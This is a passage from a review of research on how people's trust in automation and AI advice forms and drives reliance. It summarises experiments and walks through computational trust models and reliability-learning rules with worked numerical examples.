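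Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether AI or human advice has more influence. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) found in three experiments with 1,176 people that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more than those from a financial professional. Verdickt and Stradi, however, showed 3,600 Americans predictions for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and participants found human analysts the most believable, followed by analysts working with AI and then AI alone (Scoop, *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?*). Calling the AI "ChatGPT" didn't make its predictions more believable. These participants judged forecasts rather than adjusting an investment, which may explain why the results differ from those of Kappes and colleagues. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers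 Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect", so results from the investment game shouldn't be generalized to all advice.

Information about an adviser's motives can also fail to change behaviour. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let people discuss two fictional index funds with a chatbot before choosing one. One fund was strictly better than the other. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that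 a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less influence. The chatbot could give arguments for a fund, so its influence isn't a pure measure of trust.

### How far does the pattern hold?

Most of these results fit a rough rule that a description of a system's reliability changes what people say more easily than what they do, while its track record changes both. The evidence is stronger for the claim about track records. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% did change behaviour, but only a little.

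Whether ratings or behaviour changed more also depends on how we measure the change. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, before workers saw the model's score, stated accuracy affected estimates more than switching in standard deviations (0.26 compared with 0.17), but less in percentage points (2.7 compared with 5.5). People differ far more in how often they switch than in what they estimate, so a larger average change in switching counts as a smaller standardised effect. After workers saw the score, stated accuracy had a clearer effect on switching than on rated trust, which is the opposite of the rule. However, workers gave all their trust ratings at the end and had to remember how they had felt during the first twenty profiles, which makes the ratings weaker evidence.

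Small experiments could easily miss a change in behaviour of this size. A simple comparison needs about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, and He and colleagues' main experiment had 281 people in total. When a study of that size finds that a description changed ratings but not behaviour, the description may still have had an effect on behaviour that was too small to detect. It would be safer to say that a stated figure usually has a weak effect on behaviour than to say it has none.

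The participants and tasks limit what we can conclude about everyday work. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants spent about 17 minutes on the task, for $1.50 and a possible $1 bonus. Before seeing the model's advice, they did little better than chance on the first twenty profiles. A radiologist who is right far more often, and is responsible for the result, might treat the same accuracy figure differently. Most of the experiments also gave people a single overall accuracy and little reason to believe it, so we can't conclude from them how people would respond to a figure from a regulator, or to separate figures for easy and difficult cases.

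Fewer studies have examined longer exposure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of reliability depend on how much they have used a system and how noticeable its errors are. It distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

Even a hundred cases may be too few for a user to notice a small drop in an aid's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability started at 75% or 90% and then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. An aid whose reliability has dropped from 90% to 85% will make about 15 errors in the next hundred cases instead of 10. But an aid still at 90% will make 15 or more errors in about 7% of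 such runs, so even a user who counted every error couldn't be sure that reliability had dropped.

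## How do models link trust to reliance?

Some researchers link trust to reliance by fitting equations to people's ratings of their own trust. Others treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from what people do.

### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray published one of the first such models in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and could leave its pumps and heater to automatic controllers or work them by hand. After each of 60 trials over three days, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the equation for trust as:

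T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial *t*. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, F is the occurrence of a fault, and *a* is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and faults still affect trust.

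Because trust depends on its own last value, a fault affects trust for longer than the fault lasts. Suppose that φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. Trust is then 2 points below normal on the trial with the fault, 1.2 points below on the next and 0.72 on the one after, even if the plant works perfectly again. This slowness is called *inertia*. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

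Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that it works only where researchers can measure performance and faults in the same way. It also has no term to keep trust between 1 and 10.

To predict reliance, Lee and Moray also needed the operator's self-confidence, meaning confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators tended to use a controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. In the model that Lee and Moray published in 1994, use of a controller depends on this difference, on how much the person used it before, and on a personal bias. In symbols, that is roughly:

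U(t) = φU(t−1) + A[T(t) − SC(t)] + b + a(t)

U is the share of the trial spent in automatic control, SC is self-confidence, *b* is the personal bias, φ and A are weights, and *a* is again noise. In Lee's thesis, a model of this kind explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. It also described operators' behaviour in another experiment with different faults, where the operators' biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation.

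These percentages are weaker evidence about trust than they seem. If people tend to carry on with what they were doing, a model that includes their previous use of the automation will predict the next trial well whether or not trust affects reliance. A stricter test would measure how much the prediction improves when trust and self-confidence are added to a model that already includes previous use and bias.

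The straight-line relation between trust and reliance is also doubtful. Operators mostly either left a controller on for a whole trial or worked by hand for all of it, so later work described the relation with an S-shaped curve.

### Why operators are slow to switch

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, reproduced this all-or-nothing behaviour with a threshold. They started from decision field theory, Busemeyer and Townsend's 1993 model of how people deliberate. In this theory, a person's attention moves between possible events, and each moment of attention adds to the preference for one option or the other. An operator thinking about a broken automatic controller leans towards manual control, while one thinking about a fault in the manual controls leans towards the automation. The person decides once the accumulated preference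 passes a threshold.

The original theory covers single decisions, but operators decide repeatedly, and each decision affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore added a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. It follows one of two rules:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)], if the operator can see how the automation is doing

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)[B(0) − B(n−1)], if not

C is the automation's true capability, and *n* counts steps in time. The number b₁ describes how poorly the display conveys that capability. If b₁ is 1, the belief jumps straight to the true value, and if b₁ is 100, it barely moves. Without information, the belief drifts back to its starting value B(0), more slowly when b₀ is larger. Operators hold a similar belief about their own manual control. The two beliefs, B_A for the automation and B_M for manual control, then feed into trust and self-confidence:

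T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + sB_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1−s)SC(n−1) + sB_M(n) + ε(n)

Here *s*, a number from 0 to 1, sets how quickly trust and self-confidence follow the beliefs, and ε is random noise drawn separately for each. The operator's preference for automation is T − SC. The operator switches from automation to manual control only when this preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ.

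The table below works through an invented fault, with the noise left out. It uses three values Gao and Lee chose for one of their conditions: b₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27. Manual capability and self-confidence stay at 0.7, and the automation's capability has just fallen from 1 to 0.2.

| Step | Belief about automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | automatic |
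| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 | automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | manual |

At step 2 the operator already has more confidence in manual control than trust in the automation, but doesn't switch to manual until step 4. If the automation then recovers completely and the operator can watch it, the preference takes seven steps to rise above +0.27. But operators can see how capable some automation is only while they are using it. With such automation and the b₀ of 50 that Gao and Lee used, the same recovery takes about 160 steps. Random noise would usually shorten both delays.

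Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain some conflicting results. Trust in an automatic pump controller did not fully recover after its reliability improved, but in other studies people went back to using automation as soon as it recovered.

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a later version of the juice plant in four-minute trials. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls and grew larger over ten trials. Some participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. A simulation of 100 operators explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in how the use of automatic control was distributed, depending on the condition. Correlations between simulated and reported values ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute the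 lowest figure largely to one participant whose confidence collapsed when the faults began.

Some of the model's parameters were fitted to these same data, so the percentages show how well the model describes the experiment, not how well it would predict a new one. The checks on individual parameters are more informative. In the condition where the model explained 79% of the variance, removing the threshold cut this to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut it to 4%, because the simulated operators never changed their first choice. Setting *s* to 1, which removes the inertia from trust itself, lowered it only to 77%. The reliance data therefore support the threshold much more strongly than the inertia of trust, although beliefs still changed gradually when *s* was 1.

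Gao and Lee give the variance of the noise as 0.1 in the conditions with meaningful sound, but their formula produces a threshold of 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation. This small inconsistency matters to anyone rebuilding the model.

The model's main inputs are the true capabilities of the automation and the operator, each reduced to a single number. Gao and Lee could calculate these numbers from the faults they had programmed, but they acknowledge that such numbers would be hard to estimate for a complex system. An AI adviser that is good at some cases and bad at others doesn't have one level of capability.

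### Expectations that never fade

In Gao and Lee's model, a person's initial belief loses its influence while they can watch the system. Hu, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019), in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*, gave expectations a more lasting role. Their model makes trust a function of experience, cumulative trust and expectation bias. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce a version by Akash and colleagues with the same three parts:

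T(n+1) − T(n) = αₑ[E(n) − T(n)] + α_c[H(n) − T(n)] + α_b[X − T(n)]

H(n+1) = (1−γ)H(n) + γT(n)

E is the person's latest experience with the system. H is cumulative trust, an average of past trust levels that gives more weight to recent ones, and γ sets how quickly older levels lose weight. X is expectation bias, what the person expects of the system, and it stays constant during an interaction. Each α sets how strongly E, H or X affects trust.

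Suppose trust is 0.6, cumulative trust is 0.7 and expectation is 0.8. The three pulls are 0.2 for experience, 0.1 for cumulative trust and 0.05 for expectation. If the system fails, E is 0, so experience lowers trust by 0.12, while cumulative trust and expectation each raise it by 0.01. Trust falls to 0.5. If the system succeeds, E is 1 and trust rises to 0.7.

In these equations, more experience never reduces the influence of the expectation on trust. If the system in this example fails every time, trust settles at 0.16 rather than zero, because the expectation keeps raising it. If the system succeeds every time, trust settles at 0.96. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a person's general readiness to trust matters less as they get to know a system. Assuming that the expectation's influence never shrinks is more reasonable for a short experiment than for a tool that someone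 uses every day.

Hu and colleagues estimated their model from two experiments. They designed the first, with 581 participants, to raise and lower trust several times. The second, with 333 participants, added the effects of misses and false alarms. American participants trusted the automation less than Indian participants did and reacted more strongly to misses.

The model describes reliance averaged over many people, which may not match how any individual behaves. If all participants rely on a system until it makes an error and half then abandon it, average reliance falls to 50%, although no participant relies on it half of the time.

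### Fitting one driver at a time

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, avoided this problem by fitting a separate model to each person. Sixteen people sat in a driving simulator with an automated car and could turn the automation on or off. The automation never made a mistake, but participants didn't know this. At some junctions the simulation paused while they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

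The model uses the same kind of equation for all three states and updates them every second:

T(k+1) = a_T T(k) + b_T d(k) + c_T

R(k+1) = a_R R(k) + b_R d(k) + c_R

W(k+1) = a_W W(k) + b_W d(k) + c_W

T is trust, R is perceived risk and W is workload, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The input *d* is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 otherwise. For each state, *a* is the share that carries over to the next second, *b* is the effect of a construction zone, and *c* is a steady drift. The effect of a disturbance halves in about 69 seconds if *a* is 0.99 and in about 7 seconds if *a* is 0.9. For the drivers whose ratings the model fitted well, perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. Construction zones tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk and workload.

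The driver uses the automation if at least one of three conditions holds:

T > θ_T, or R < θ_R, or W > θ_W

Each θ is a personal threshold. These thresholds make trust ratings easier to interpret, because people use rating scales differently. A trust rating of 0.6 might be high for one driver and low for another, but if a driver turns the automation on at 0.7, then at 0.6 that driver is close to doing so. Unlike Gao and Lee's model, this one uses the same threshold for switching on and off, so a driver whose trust fluctuates around it would keep switching the automation on and off.

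Jeevanandam and Jain counted a fit as good if the typical error for every rating was at most 10 points out of 100 and the model was right about reliance more than 80% of the time. Nine of the 16 drivers met the ratings criterion, 13 met the reliance criterion, and seven met both. The reliance result looks better than it is because, for three of the 13, the simulated ratings never crossed a threshold, so the model predicted that those drivers would never switch. Two of them never did, so the model was 100% right about them, and it was about 90% right about the third.

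In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half for each of the seven well-fitted drivers. The model predicted reliance with more than 80% accuracy for four of them, and for one driver it predicted all three takeovers from the automation. For two others its accuracy was about 41% and 36%, worse than random guessing.

Because the automation always worked and construction zones were the only input, the model can't predict how trust would change after a failure. It shows how road conditions affect people's willingness to use reliable automation, which is closer to situational trust than to trust from experience.

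### Inferring trust from behaviour

Asking for ratings interrupts the task, so some models infer trust from behaviour instead. In 2015, Xu and Dudek published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo, for people who supervise a robot and sometimes step in to correct it. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, note that Xu and Dudek trained a separate model for each user. Its rule for trust, again from the review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, is:

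t(k) ≈ t(k−1) + w₀ + w₁p(k) + w₂[p(k) − p(k−1)], with random variation σ

Here t(k) is trust in period *k*, and p(k) is the robot's performance from 0 to 1. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ stand for a general bias, the effect of current performance and the effect of a change in performance. OPTIMo's rule for behaviour gives the probability that the person steps in:

Probability of intervening = S(v₀ + v₁t(k) + v₂[t(k) − t(k−1)] + v₃e(k))

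S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The value e(k) shows whether the task has changed. The *v* weights set the baseline and the effects of trust, of a change in trust and of a change of task. OPTIMo can also use occasional reports from the person about their trust.

Suppose a model infers a person's trust in a robot on three levels. Before the robot's latest attempt, the person has a 20% chance of being at low trust, 50% at medium and 30% at high. The robot then fails, and each failure has a 30% chance of moving someone down one level. The chances of low, medium and high trust become 35%, 44% and 21%.

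Next, the model updates the chance of each trust level based on what the person does. Suppose that people intervene 60% of the time at low trust, 30% at medium and 10% at high. If this person intervenes, we multiply the chance of each trust level by the matching rate, which gives 0.210, 0.132 and 0.021. We then divide each result by their total so that the chances add up to 100% again.

| Trust | Before the attempt | After the failure | If the person intervenes | If they do not |
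|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 58% | 22% |
| Medium | 50% | 44% | 36% | 48% |
| High | 30% | 21% | 6% | 30% |

If the person leaves the robot alone, the chances in this example return almost to where they began, because the failure suggests lower trust and the lack of intervention suggests higher trust by nearly the same amount.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that OPTIMo predicts behaviour accurately but ignores risk, and they suggest adding self-confidence to the model. They also report that a later Bayesian model by Guo and Yang predicted trust better than both OPTIMo and Lee and Moray's equation on another dataset.

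Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar idea to AI advice. They analysed data from 245 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who passed an attention check. In each of 20 tasks, a worker read a profile of a person, saw an AI's prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and accepted or rejected the prediction. The worker then learned whether that decision was correct. The AI was correct in 15 of the 20 tasks. Workers gained 10 points for each correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for each wrong one, depending on their group.

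Their hidden Markov model places each worker in one of three trust states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current one and not on the whole history before it. Three probabilities define the model:

Initial trust: P(z₁ | x₁, o)

Change in trust: P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Reliance: P(accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Here zₜ is the hidden state on task *t*, xₜ covers the profile and the size of the penalty, and *o* is the worker's background. eₜ₋₁ records whether the worker accepted the last advice and whether that advice was right. Li and colleagues used a form of logistic regression for each probability and estimated all three together from the workers' choices.

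The model was tested on workers whose data had not been used to fit it. It predicted their individual decisions better than three general-purpose machine-learning methods and a model in which workers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting advice. It also predicted individual decisions significantly better than an adapted version of Hu and colleagues' model, although that version sometimes did as well at predicting what share of workers would accept the advice. We might expect this pattern if averages hide differences between people.

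The method predicts the next decision from the single most likely trust state, which can matter when the evidence is mixed. In the robot example, the person who intervened has a 58% chance of being at low trust. The chance that they will intervene again is 60% if we assume low trust, but 46% if we average over all three levels, so the best guess changes from intervening to leaving the robot alone. Both figures assume that trust doesn't change before the next decision.

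A bigger question is whether the hidden states represent trust. Li and colleagues didn't compare them with trust ratings, but labelled them low, medium and high according to how often workers in each state would accept the advice. Frequent acceptance might reflect high trust, but it might also reflect low self-confidence or a habit of clicking "accept".

Some of the estimated changes fit the name "trust" well. For workers who had accepted the last piece of advice, the chance of staying in the high state was about 15 percentage points greater if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Others are puzzling. Workers in the low state who had accepted advice were 23 points *less* likely to move up to the medium state if the advice had been right, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these states were simply levels of trust. With only 20 decisions from each worker, the estimate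 may be unreliable, but it is a reason not to treat the labels as measurements.

### Is one trust number enough?

All of these models represent trust in the system as a single number or level. Xie, Bodala and colleagues argue in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* that a single value isn't enough to predict people's choices. They had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone that searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. In each scenario, participants could let the drone choose between two locations or lose points to steer it themselves. They also rated how capable the drone was, how much it favoured risky options (which the researchers called its intention), and how much they trusted it overall.

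The researchers modelled the decisions of the 200 participants who thought they were working with a robot. Their full model used perceived capability, perceived intention, the participant's own preference for the risky option, and the part of the trust rating that capability and intention didn't explain. They compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A model with only the overall trust rating scored 82 points worse than the full model, a very large difference. Removing only the unexplained part of the trust rating worsened the score by 37 points, so the overall rating contained some of the useful information, but far from all of it.

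The estimates also show that a single trust rating can be a misleading guide to reliance. For an average participant who prefers the safer location and rates the drone's capability at 0.5 out of 1, raising the rating of its appetite for risk from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the model's predicted chance of leaving the choice to the drone from about 81% to 60%. For a participant who prefers the riskier location, the same change raises the chance from about 48% to 77%. Yet in the separate model of trust ratings, a greater perceived appetite for risk went with slightly higher trust on average. A cautious person might therefore trust a drone more when it seems more willing to take risks, but be less willing to let it choose.

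Participants who believed another person was steering the drone reported more trust than those who believed a robot was steering it, but the two groups didn't differ detectably in how often they gave up control.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to models with one trust number, because the trust-only model also left out the participant's own preference, which isn't a kind of trust. A model with overall trust and that preference might have done much better, but Xie and colleagues don't report one. The results also come from a game in which "intention" meant only a taste for risk in two of the three tasks, so they don't show how many dimensions trust has in general.

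Few modellers claim that trust alone determines reliance. Lee and Moray added self-confidence, and Jeevanandam and Jain later added perceived risk and workload. For three of the 16 drivers in Jeevanandam and Jain's study, perceived risk was the only state that crossed its threshold, so a model with only trust would have missed what seemed to explain their decisions. Workload mattered for just one driver, perhaps because participants had no second task.

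Li and colleagues' model lets feedback affect decisions both directly and through a hidden state meant to represent trust. Removing either route made the model significantly worse at predicting individual decisions. Removing the direct effect of the profile and the penalty made no significant difference, which suggests that these mainly worked through the hidden state. If that state does represent trust, a recent success or failure affects whether people accept advice beyond its effect on their trust.

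Other gaps appear only when researchers try to change behaviour. Hussein and colleagues describe Clare's model of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. It predicted that lowering operators' initial trust would improve performance because they would intervene more. In the experiment, lowering trust made no difference to overall performance and led to more errors. It helped frequent video gamers, who may have had enough spare attention for the extra work. The model included workload, but not how much work a particular person could handle.

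Hussein and colleagues point out that a model with every relevant factor would need data from extensive experiments. Even a model with three states can need more data than a short drive provides. One of Jeevanandam and Jain's drivers reported the same workload throughout the first half of the drive, so the model could not learn from that half what would change it. The driver's workload did change in the second half, and the model's accuracy about reliance was 41%, compared with 91% when it was fitted to the whole drive.

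## Which learning rule best fits people's reliability judgements?

A *learning rule* is a formula for how much a user's estimate of a system's reliability changes after the system succeeds or fails. Every model of trust from experience needs one, but most combine it with assumptions about self-confidence, risk or behaviour, which makes the rule hard to test separately. The ship task allows a more direct test because participants gave a new estimate of the aid's reliability after every vessel. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used these estimates to compare seven learning rules and a baseline in which people learn nothing.

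### Counting successes and failures

The *beta-binomial rule* estimates reliability by counting:

r = (p + S) / (p + q + S + F)

Here *r* is the estimate, and S and F are the numbers of successes and failures so far. *p* and *q* describe the person's prior as if the person had already seen *p* successes and *q* failures. With a flat prior, which treats every level of reliability as equally likely, *p* and *q* are both 1. Twenty correct answers and no errors then give an estimate of 21/22, or about 0.95. If the system's reliability never changes, the rule is Bayesian, meaning it follows the laws of probability for revising a belief.

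Under this rule, the order of outcomes makes no difference, and each new outcome has less weight than the one before. After 20 outcomes, the next one moves the estimate 1/23 of the way towards that outcome. After 200, it moves the estimate 1/203 of the way. This is sensible for a system whose reliability stays the same, but slow for one whose reliability changes. If an aid is right in 95 of its first 100 cases and its reliability then drops to 55%, the estimate takes about another 100 cases to fall to 75%.

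### Moving by a fraction of the error

The *delta rule* keeps the size of the step constant:

r(t) = r(t−1) + α[x(t) − r(t−1)]

The outcome x(t) is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome.

Older outcomes gradually lose their influence, which produces a recency effect. An outcome from *k* occasions ago has a weight of α(1−α)ᵏ, so with α = 0.2 the latest outcome has a weight of 20% and one from ten occasions earlier about 2%. The estimate also adapts quickly. When the aid's reliability drops from 95% to 55%, an estimate with α = 0.2 falls, on average, to 75% after three or four cases.

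However, the estimate also reacts to chance. If an aid's reliability stays at 75%, an estimate with α = 0.2 typically differs from that figure by about 14 percentage points. Lowering α to 0.03 reduces this to about 5 points, but the estimate then takes about 23 cases to reflect the same drop.

### A slow learner and a fast one

The *two-kernel delta rule* avoids choosing between speed and stability by running two delta rules at once. Both start from the same estimate, but one has a low learning rate and the other a high one:

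s(t) = s(t−1) + α_slow[x(t) − s(t−1)]

f(t) = f(t−1) + α_fast[x(t) − f(t−1)]

The person normally reports the slow estimate, *s*. When the two estimates differ by more than a threshold T, they report the fast one, *f*, because a large difference suggests that the system has changed.

The table is for an aid that gets twenty cases right, then one wrong, then three more right. The beta-binomial rule has a flat prior. The delta and two-kernel rules both start at 0.5. The delta rule has a learning rate of 0.2, and the two-kernel rule has learning rates of 0.05 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.15.

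| After | Beta-binomial | Delta | Slow learner | Fast learner | Two-kernel report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 correct | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 wrong | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 more correct | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 3 more correct | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The error lowers the beta-binomial estimate by 4 points, the delta estimate by 20 and the two-kernel report by 40. The two-kernel report then regains 19 points after a single success, because the fast estimate is again close to the slow one.

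Switching between two learners can make reported reliability fall after a correct answer. If the aid in this example had made no errors, the two-kernel report would have been 1.00 after 23 correct answers and 0.85 after 24. The twenty-fourth correct answer brings the gap between the two estimates below the threshold, so the person goes back to the slow estimate. The average values that Strickland and colleagues later fitted to participants don't produce this drop during a run of correct answers, but other combinations of values can.

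### Sampling memories and detecting changes

People may recall a few past cases when asked for a judgement, as in *memory sampling* rules, instead of keeping a running estimate. In one version, a person recalls a single outcome, and the chance of recalling each outcome equals its weight in the delta rule. With α = 0.2, someone who has seen the sequence in the table has about a 10% chance of recalling the error and answering close to 0. Otherwise they almost always answer close to 1. Their average answer is 0.90, the same as under the delta rule, so only the scatter of the answers can distinguish the two rules.

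In another version, people sometimes recall the latest outcome and sometimes the average of everything they have seen. Under *contingent sampling*, they recall what happened after similar runs of outcomes. The sequence in the table ends with two correct answers. Two correct answers in a row had occurred twenty times before, and the aid was right on the next case in 19 of them, so the estimate is 0.95.

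Gallistel and colleagues proposed a *change-point rule* in 2014, based on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps their current estimate until the recent outcomes fit it badly, then considers whether the system's reliability has changed. If the evidence is strong enough, they mark a change point and count only the outcomes since then. If it isn't, they reconsider the last change point and may remove it. Estimates under this rule stay level for long stretches and then jump.

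### The comparison on the ship data

Strickland and colleagues used data from three experiments by Hutchinson's group, which had 240 students in eight conditions after exclusions. Each student classified 120 or 160 vessels. In the three conditions where the aid's reliability dropped temporarily, the researchers told students at the start that it had been 90% reliable in the past.

For each student, Strickland and colleagues found the parameter values that made each rule fit best, and allowed for random noise in the answers. They then compared the rules with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which a lower score is better:

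BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

*L* is the likelihood of the student's answers under the rule, *n* is the number of answers and *k* is the number of parameters. With 160 answers, each extra parameter adds about 5 points to the score. The two-kernel rule has two more parameters than the delta rule, so it gets a lower score only if it describes a student's answers clearly better.

When the researchers added up the scores of all the students in each condition, the two-kernel rule fit best in seven of the eight conditions, scoring 87 to 449 points better than the delta rule. In the eighth, one of the sampling rules fit best, but only because of one student with unusual answers. Without that student, the two-kernel rule did. The beta-binomial rule scored 376 to 2,645 points worse than the best rule.

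The results for individuals were much more mixed. For 83% of the students, one rule or another was clearly best, meaning that the evidence favoured it over the runner-up by at least 3.2 to 1 (a BIC difference of only about 2.3). The table shows the percentage of these students best fitted by each rule. It combines the three sampling rules, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Aid's reliability | Two-kernel | Delta | Sampling | Change-point | Beta-binomial | No learning |
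|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 42 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| 60%, then 75% | 37 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 95% and 55% in turn, starting high | 37 | 11 | 7 | 37 | 0 | 7 |
| 95% and 55% in turn, starting low | 22 | 17 | 30 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| 75% throughout | 26 | 9 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 90%, with a drop to 30% | 17 | 22 | 30 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| 90%, with a drop to 50% | 48 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 26 |
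| 90%, with a drop to 70% | 21 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 47 |

The beta-binomial rule fit best for no more than 9% of these students in any condition. The share who showed no learning ranged from 4% to 47%, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 7%. This share was highest in the condition where the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for forty vessels and then recovered. Some of these students may have noticed nothing worth learning, and others may have paid little attention to the slider.

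Even when each sampling rule is counted separately, the two-kernel rule best fit more students than any other rule in only three conditions, and it tied for first in two more. Its success in the summed scores therefore doesn't mean that most people learn this way. Students whose answers fit one rule far better than another have more influence on a sum, and a flexible rule that is seldom far from the best also does well in one.

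### Why two learning rates fit better than one

The delta rule had trouble fitting two patterns at once. People's estimates changed sharply after the latest outcome, but they also followed the aid's reliability slowly over dozens of vessels. With the best-fitting learning rate, the rule underestimated the reaction to the latest outcome. When Strickland and colleagues raised the rate to match that reaction, the rule no longer followed the slower changes.

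A low learning rate can also explain why a bad period had lasting effects on students' estimates. At a rate of 0.03, about 30% of the effect of an earlier outcome remains after forty more vessels, compared with almost none at a rate of 0.2.

The average fitted slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, the average fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44, and the average threshold between 0.15 and 0.35, depending on the condition. With the average values from the condition in which reliability went from 90% to 75%, the reported estimate is 0.88 after twenty correct answers. One error lowers it only to 0.85, but a second error in a row lowers it to 0.42, because the gap now exceeds the threshold. This is only an illustration, since an average of many people's parameters may not describe any one of them. The fitted noise was large, with a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points on the 100-point slider.

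Recent outcomes are a good guide when a system's reliability changes, for example after a cyberattack. But the beta-binomial rule did badly even when the aid's reliability stayed at 75%, the condition that should suit it best. The students couldn't know that the reliability would stay constant, so paying attention to recent outcomes was a reasonable precaution. It misled them slightly in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block, which made a success a little less likely after another success. This also explains why contingent sampling fitted so poorly. A student who remembered what had followed earlier successes would have lowered their estimate after a success, and the students did the opposite.

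The slider's design may have affected the result for the change-point rule. In the experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, the slider stayed where the participant had left it, so the easiest response was to leave it alone. Forsgren and colleagues argued that this could make gradual learning look like sudden jumps. In the ship task, the slider returned to 50 after every vessel, which removed the incentive to leave an old answer in place but may have pulled answers towards the middle. Strickland and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for distorted probability estimates, and the two-kernel rule still fit best.

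The amount of experience may matter too. Studies that supported the change-point rule typically gave each participant thousands of cases. After months with a system, an operator might reasonably ignore ordinary variation and reconsider its reliability only when something unusual happens.

### The case for Bayesian models

Bayesian models have had more success with ratings of trust. In 2018, Wang, Zhang and Yang applied the beta-binomial rule to people's trust in automation and their estimates of its reliability. Strickland and colleagues report that the rule described some participants' estimates reasonably well, but that others changed their estimates faster than it predicted.

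Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let successes and failures count by different amounts:

after a success: a increases by w_s

after a failure: b increases by w_f

trust = a / (a + b)

The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's prior, and w_s and w_f are the weights of a success and a failure. If both starting values are 1, w_s is 1 and w_f is 2.5, trust is 0.95 after twenty successes, falls to 0.86 after one failure, and rises to 0.87 after three more successes.

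If the system's reliability is a constant *r*, trust eventually settles at:

r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f]

With these weights, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78. More experience won't correct this underestimate, but trust would converge on the true reliability if the two weights were equal.

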